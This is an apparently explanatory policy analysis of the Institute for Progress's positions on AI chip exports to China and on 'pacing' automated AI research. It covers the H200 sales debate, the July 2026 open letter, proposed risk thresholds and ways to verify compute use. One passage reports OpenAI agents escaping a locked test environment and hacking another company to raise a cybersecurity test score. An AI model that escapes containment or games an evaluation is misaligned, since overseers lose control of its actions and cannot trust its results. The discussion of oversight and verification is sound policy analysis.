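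The Trump administration has since rescinded the January 2025 framework that Burga wanted to amend, as CNAS recounts in its history of the controls. A bill now in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks for exported chips. American Action Forum lists the bill with several others meant to preserve the American lead, including the AI OVERWATCH Act.

### People who connect the groups

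Burga's proposal drew on work by the same group of organizations. He, Fist and CNAS's Vivek Chilukuri had written a CNAS working paper on securing the chip supply chain, and he referred readers to Asher Brass and Onni Aarne's 2024 IAPS report on location checks.

Janet Egan, who now runs IFP's emerging technology work, was previously deputy director of CNAS's technology program, according to Just Security. While she was at CNAS, she and Lennart Heim argued that the US should rent AI chips to China instead of selling them, because a rented chip can stay in an American company's data center and the company can cut off the customer. Egan therefore already shared IFP's objection to outright sales when she joined.

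The documented links with CSET and ChinaTalk are looser. Burga's proposal reproduces a CSET chart of the performance limits in the export rules, and Grunewald and Fist cite a 2022 CSET study of how China's military gets AI chips. Think tanks often cite each other, so this is weak evidence of a working relationship. ChinaTalk has published some of Fist's writing, according to Oxford AIGI's *Tim Fist*, but that doesn't amount to a partnership between the organizations.

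### The dispute over selling Nvidia's chips to China

Smuggling matters less if Chinese companies can buy good chips legally, and IFP has repeatedly argued against proposed sales. In April 2025, it urged the government to stop Nvidia from selling 1.3 million H20s, a chip weakened to comply with export rules. The government restricted the H20 that month but later agreed to license limited sales. In October, IFP analyzed the B30A, a chip from Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell. President Trump decided in November not to allow its export.

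The H200, the best chip of the previous generation, Hopper, came next. IFP published *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* on December 7, 2025. The next day, the US approved sales on condition that the government receive 25% of the revenue (Wang and Delach, *Acceleration or Autonomy?*).

IFP estimated how much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 each country would get. With no chip sales to China and no smuggling, the US would get 21 to 49 times as much as China. The higher figure assumes that American companies make full use of a fast, low-precision type of calculation that Blackwell chips can do and Hopper chips can't. IFP then modeled nine scenarios for H200 sales, varying Chinese demand and how easily manufacturers could expand supply. With no limit on sales, the American advantage fell to between 1.3 and 6.7 times (the low end is 1.2 in IFP's summary).

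The lowest figures depend on very large Chinese purchases. IFP assumed that Beijing would provide up to $15 billion in subsidies and that Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as they would have on Blackwells. If Beijing limited purchases to protect its own chipmakers, the American advantage would shrink much less.

Supporters of chip sales to China think restricting them is what Beijing wants. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they write their software for them and keep paying an American company, which can spend the money on better chips. If they can't, they have to buy from Huawei, which gains customers, revenue and experience. In May 2025, *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, called cutting US companies off from the whole Chinese market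 "a cure worse than the disease". Nvidia had just said it expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion because of the restrictions on its H20 chip.

David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, defined success by market share. According to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, he said the US will have won if 80% of the world runs on American technology in five years, and will have lost if Huawei has 80%. After the H200 decision, ITIF (2025) said China would get good American chips but not the best ones.

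IFP disputed both parts of this case. It argued that the H200's age matters less than it seems, because a company can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. At the end of 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly known AI clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips. By IFP's estimate, a Chinese company could use H200s to match an American training cluster for about 50% more money. IFP also objected to Nvidia's claim that Blackwell was 30 times better at running models, because it compared single chips rather than chips of equal cost, under conditions that favored Blackwell.

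On dependence, IFP argued that Huawei already can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's supply without taking sales from Huawei. IFP expected Chinese chipmakers to produce only 1 to 2% as much as the US in 2026, and it expected Beijing to keep subsidizing them whatever Washington did. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cited IFP's production estimates, which put the US at the equivalent of 6.89 million top-end Nvidia chips and Huawei at 62,000 to 160,000.

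IFP's answer is convincing as long as factories are the bottleneck. It is less convincing over five or ten years, the period Sacks had in mind, because Huawei's suppliers are expanding quickly and Nvidia might eventually take orders that Huawei could otherwise fill. Wang and Delach, student analysts at CSET, found that Chinese commentators were also debating whether to buy H200s and speed up AI development or do without them and become self-sufficient.

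Carnegie Endowment (2025) took a middle position. It argued that selling China millions of chips could upend the AI race, but that selling small numbers gradually, and using each shipment as leverage, might increase Nvidia's market share without giving up America's overall advantage in computing power.

### What the January 2026 rule allowed

BIS put the H200 decision into effect in January 2026. It would review license applications case by case and cap sales to China at half the volume shipped to US customers. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that this could allow sales of between 787,000 and one million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself that year. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated about 890,000 chips and warned of a serious boost to Chinese AI. The two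 estimates are close mainly because both apply the 50% cap to similar sales figures.

The rule also required exporters to certify that sales to China would not leave American customers with fewer chips. BIS gave no method for checking this, so IFP supplied one, along with a list of questions to ask applicants. This let IFP argue for fewer exports without reopening a decision the president had already made.

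IFP found only weak public evidence that selling H200s already in stock would deprive American buyers, who had mostly moved on to newer chips. But factories, memory suppliers and packaging plants were all sold out, so every 100,000 new H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 Blackwell chips. The US would then lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

This finding also weakens the complaint about lost revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected to be "short" of meeting demand even with $1 trillion in sales of its newer chips through 2027, so Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes outside China's market to other buyers. The complaint is stronger for old stock. Nvidia had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, worth about $19 billion at the $27,000 per chip that Chinese buyers were reportedly offered. IFP found little sign that Americans wanted these chips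 at current prices, so its case against selling them to China has to rest on what China would do with them.

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, but Beijing was slow to let them in. Nvidia made about 250,000 new ones, then stopped in early March while it waited for Chinese import approvals and moved the capacity to its next generation of chips. In mid-March, Huang said that China had approved the imports and that production would restart. The delay supports IFP's view that Beijing will protect its own chipmakers whatever the US does, and it makes the scenarios with unlimited Chinese buying look less likely.

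### How long a lead, and what for

On October 19, 2026, the Institute for Progress published "How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China", which argues that the government could double the current lead by the end of 2027 using powers it already has. With those powers, the administration would not have to wait for Congress to pass bills such as the Chip Security Act.

Outside estimates suggest that doubling the American lead would bring it to about 12 to 18 months. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the lead at about six months that October, The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reported. In November, Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in *America and China*, published in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency. Wang also estimated that the US had about seven times as much computing power as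 China, far below IFP's 21 to 49 times. But Wang was describing total capacity, while IFP was projecting one year's new chips in a world without exports or smuggling.

IFP's August 2026 report also aims, among other things, to extend the lead. Fist and colleagues direct the fifteenth of their 23 recommendations, the first on this subject, at Congress and BIS. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary in Noah Smith's newsletter, explains that a longer lead would allow more time to manage the risks of AI and give the US more leverage.

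This aim explains much of the disagreement with Sacks. Selling China older chips can look like progress if winning means that most of the world uses American technology. But for someone who wants time to deal with dangerous AI before a rival catches up, every large shipment is a setback because it shortens that time, however much Nvidia earns.

Anthropic has also called for tighter chip controls, and it would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Critics who discount Nvidia's arguments because Nvidia profits from chip sales should apply the same test to Anthropic.

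## Automated AI research: IFP between safety-focused and industry-aligned groups

IFP wants a longer lead over China partly so that the US has more time to deal with dangerous AI. On July 28, 2026, people inside the AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government to help them gain time in another way. They were worried about automated AI research, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. IFP answered the letter nine days later.

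### The letter

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of such research.

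The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz attributed much of the letter's appeal to this, since people could sign it without agreeing on how bad the risks are or when to act. The letter had 1,224 signatures within about a day and more than 1,300 by the time IFP replied. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies endorsed it. By one early count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

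The timing helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which its agents escaped a locked test environment and also hacked another company, Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said the world might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare.

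### IFP's verdict on the letter's three claims

Fist and colleagues thought the letter did little to justify its request. They broke its argument into three claims and checked each: that AI companies are close to fully automating AI research, that full automation would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response.

They find some empirical support for the first claim. AI research takes both software engineering and "research taste", a sense of which experiments are worth trying. The evidence on engineering is stronger, since the tasks AI can complete keep getting longer. On taste, they cite an Anthropic project in which AI models proposed and tested ideas on an open safety problem. The models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. They also cite a simple forecast by METR, a nonprofit that measures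 AI capabilities, that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

They couldn't establish whether partial automation was already making AI improve faster. Anthropic's own measurements suggested it was, but measurements by Epoch AI, an independent research group, showed no recent speedup. Even full automation might only keep progress at its current rate if computing power runs short or new ideas get harder to find.

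That part of the verdict is already out of date. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

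The second claim, about risk, rests more on argument than on data. IFP says automation could make AI more dangerous by bringing dangerous capabilities sooner and by reducing how much of the research people oversee. It then considers three kinds of harm. In some fields, especially biology, attackers may gain from AI faster than defenders can. Companies may lose control of their models, as OpenAI briefly did in July. A company that keeps its best models to itself could become far more powerful than everyone else. IFP calls these risks plausible and hard to measure.

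IFP defines serious risks as acute threats to national security or public safety, such as cyberattacks and biological attacks, and never mentions human extinction. When Noah Smith introduced Fist and Khan's shorter version of the argument in his newsletter, he wrote more bluntly that there was a substantial chance of AI killing most people on Earth within a decade or two.

On the third claim, IFP's answer is that it depends on what "pacing" means.

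### What IFP took from CSET

Much of this analysis comes from a workshop that CSET held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues published the findings in January 2026 as *When AI Builds AI*. Saif Khan of IFP, who later wrote the August report with Fist and others, helped organize the workshop or draft the findings, and Peter Wildeford, a cofounder of IAPS, was another author. This work connects IFP and CSET much more closely than the citations in their work on chips do.

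The workshop participants disagreed about where automation would lead. Some expected each improvement to speed up the next until AI far surpassed people. Others expected progress to stall on whatever AI couldn't do. For instance, if coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, their work as a whole goes less than twice as fast. A third possibility was that researchers would keep finding new work that only people could do.

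Toner and colleagues doubted that new evidence would settle the disagreement soon, because each side can explain away results it didn't expect. If AI struggles to use a mouse, for example, one person may see a basic limit where another sees a software problem that will soon be fixed. They still agreed that an explosive acceleration was possible and that governments should prepare for it.

IFP's list of information that companies should share closely follows CSET's list of indicators. Both include how AI performs on long and messy tasks, how much research companies delegate to it, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. The two routes to danger also appear in CSET's study, where CSET credits them to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025). CSET also used the phrase "low-regret" for measures such as better defenses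 against cyberattacks. But CSET only listed options, because the workshop had not settled on strong recommendations. IFP turned much of that list into requests to particular agencies.

### Pacing as an if-then rule

Under IFP's version of pacing, the government and companies would first work out which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move staff and computing power out of that research. Those resources could go toward spreading existing AI through the economy, making models safer, or helping society withstand attacks.

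This could free up a lot of computing power, since IFP says leading AI companies use more of it to develop new models than to serve customers. It also means "paced" AI could improve much faster than it does today. IFP mainly wants to prevent a jump as big as Claude Mythos from happening every week or every day.

Thresholds also have a political advantage. Someone who expects AI progress to stall gives up little by accepting a limit they think no company will reach. IFP hopes this will let people with very different forecasts agree on a policy.

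It gives only examples of possible thresholds. One is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. Another is a series of incidents in which misbehaving models cause more than a set amount of harm.

Anthropic's experience suggests that agreeing on a number won't be enough. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in its investigation. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times includes values on both sides of the threshold, and a company that would have to move its researchers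 to other work if it met the threshold has a reason to prefer a lower value.

IFP proposes five tests for anything the government does in the meantime. A policy should:

1. Target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
2. Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks never materialize.
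4. Avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. Avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

### The main recommendations

IFP wants Congress to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, at least $84 million a year, which would pay for 184 staff. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, has proposed a similar $50 to $100 million. IFP cares even more about CAISI's position in government. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, place staff inside AI companies, and pay for some of their safety work. CAISI would also write the guidelines that contain the thresholds.

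IFP treats disclosure of how companies manage risk differently from disclosure of how their research works. It wants Congress to require companies to publish their risk management plans and the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. It also wants mandatory incident reports to the government and legal protection for employees who raise concerns. The FRONTIER Act, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act cover most of these proposals. According to IFP, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in.

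IFP also wants companies to publish much more about their research, including how they divide their computing power and how often people check AI's work, but it would leave this voluntary. This is odd, because IFP says the public interest in such information is "extraordinary" and outweighs commercial concerns. Toner and colleagues offer a better reason for caution about requiring disclosure. Some former officials at the workshop said that companies already share a good deal informally, and that a strict legal duty could put their lawyers in charge of what they release.

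Companies have since released some of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes how its researchers use coding agents and announces that the company has built an "automated research intern", which can handle well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic let METR study its research from the inside. But under a voluntary system the company decides what outsiders see, and Anthropic redacted parts of METR's public report, as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

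The most unusual recommendations concern verification, meaning ways for rivals to check that everyone is keeping an agreement. IFP warns that without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because it is much easier for inspectors to tell whether a data center is switched off than what it is computing. Power meters could help distinguish training a model from running one, since training usually draws more electricity, in large synchronized peaks. Inspectors could also check a small sample of the work by rerunning it. Both methods need testing, because someone might disguise one kind of computing as another.

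By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on these problems. IFP proposes a consortium of government, companies and philanthropists to fund the work. In one proposed competition, teams would sign mock agreements about how to use small clusters of chips, and could win prizes for breaking their agreement undetected or for catching another team breaking theirs. IFP also wants the US to discuss verification and shared risk guidelines with China.

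Other recommendations would help even if AI research never became fully automated. IFP recommends using AI to find and fix flaws in widely used software, and spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system for new pathogens. Better defenses would let AI progress further before anyone needed to slow it down. IFP also considers them urgent because it expects Chinese organizations to have models as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026.

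Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the letter, summarized the report in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*. He wrote that the recommendations would give countries, especially the US, more options as powerful systems arrive (Clark, 2026).

### Where other groups stand

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the letter was too mild. In comments that Mowshowitz reprinted, Soares compared AI to a bridge, saying that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if some engineers put its chance of collapse at 2 to 20% and others at over 90%. He also dismissed the letter's "security measures" as futile once AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. IFP relies heavily on such measures, so it disagrees with MIRI about much more than timing.

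The AI Futures Project wants the US and China to agree on a slowdown that each can verify without trusting the other. Daniel Kokotajlo of the project welcomed the letter and became more optimistic that governments would choose well. He and IFP want many of the same tools, but he already wants a slowdown, while IFP would wait until a threshold is crossed.

In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But an agreement between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law, a problem that one OpenAI signatory of the July letter also raised. The only antitrust protection IFP asks for would let companies share information about attempts to copy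 their models.

Groups that favor lighter regulation have concentrated on state laws. In January, the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity and its allies asked Congress to temporarily override certain state AI laws while it develops a national framework (*Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter*, 2026). They argued that conflicting state rules threaten national security. TechFreedom, a think tank skeptical of technology regulation, is less confident that Congress will do this. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, the think tank's Andy Jung (2026) discussed a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would create national AI rules. He argued that overriding state laws would take a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

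IFP does not say in its August report whether federal law should override state AI laws, and it doesn't seem to have published a view elsewhere. It may soon need one, because Obernolte and Trahan also introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose disclosure rules IFP likes. Federal disclosure rules are an obvious concession to offer Democrats in exchange for overriding state laws. If that trade were proposed, IFP would have to decide whether the rules it wants are worth losing state laws that may be stricter in other ways. It has avoided the question so far by declaring the FRONTIER Act's broader provisions outside the scope of its report.

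FAI is harder to place. Dean Ball, a senior fellow there before he joined OpenAI, signed the July letter. He wrote that he didn't know whether slowing AI would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan. His view is very close to IFP's, but he was speaking for himself. FAI's work with IFP on permits and industrial policy doesn't show where it stands on disclosure or state AI laws.

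### Pressure from both sides

Safety advocates can reasonably say that IFP leaves the dangerous case without a binding rule. If a company crosses one of IFP's thresholds, this would "trigger consideration" of moving resources elsewhere, but nobody would have to act. IFP says explicitly that it isn't asking the government or companies to commit to any particular guidelines, and that they needn't follow the guidelines to the letter. It also never says what incentives would persuade a company to give up its most valuable research while its rivals continue.

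Others have proposed stricter versions. In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, Davidson (2025) proposed that companies watch for early signs of acceleration and pause development if they see them, unless they already have specified protections in place. Mowshowitz, who shares IFP's interest in preparing first, would require any company that fails safety tests to stop training frontier models until it passes. Both proposals would let companies continue if they can show their work is safe, so IFP could adopt something similar without endorsing a general halt.

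IFP's defense is that nobody knows enough yet to write a good binding rule. It also fears that a frightened public would demand a bad one, such as a ban on new data centers. These are fair reasons to prepare early, but weaker reasons to leave the trigger vague, because a government that has promised only to consider acting is likely to improvise when the time comes.

A reader of Fist and Khan's essay raised another problem, asking how the US can slow its most advanced research and extend its lead at the same time. IFP replies in its full report that a bigger lead would let American companies move computing power into safety work without China overtaking them. They could also use the lead to go faster. Mowshowitz doubts that the US would often be willing to use up its whole lead for the sake of safety, and IFP's plan would not require it to.

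Industry groups could make the opposite complaint, that thresholds and reports are the first stage of heavy regulation. They could argue that Congress might turn voluntary guidelines into law after the next incident, and that CAISI would already have staff inside the companies to enforce them. IFP calls $84 million a minimum and says that managing a real response would probably take much more. It also notes that the government could enforce limits on American companies today by threatening legal action, which would concern those companies' lawyers.

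IFP partly addresses this in its text. It rejects legal duties to disclose research data, asks that the guidelines keep AI companies commercially viable, and lists avoiding a regulator that could be misused as one of its five tests. But IFP doesn't say what would stop a later Congress from going further, and no think tank could guarantee that Congress wouldn't.

The plan's greatest weakness is timing. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the government may have to decide, before anyone has built reliable verification tools, whether to slow AI research. IFP expects intelligence agencies would then do much of the checking. It concedes that a dependable international agreement made with today's technology would probably require large-scale inspections or data center shutdowns, blunt measures of the kind it hopes to avoid.
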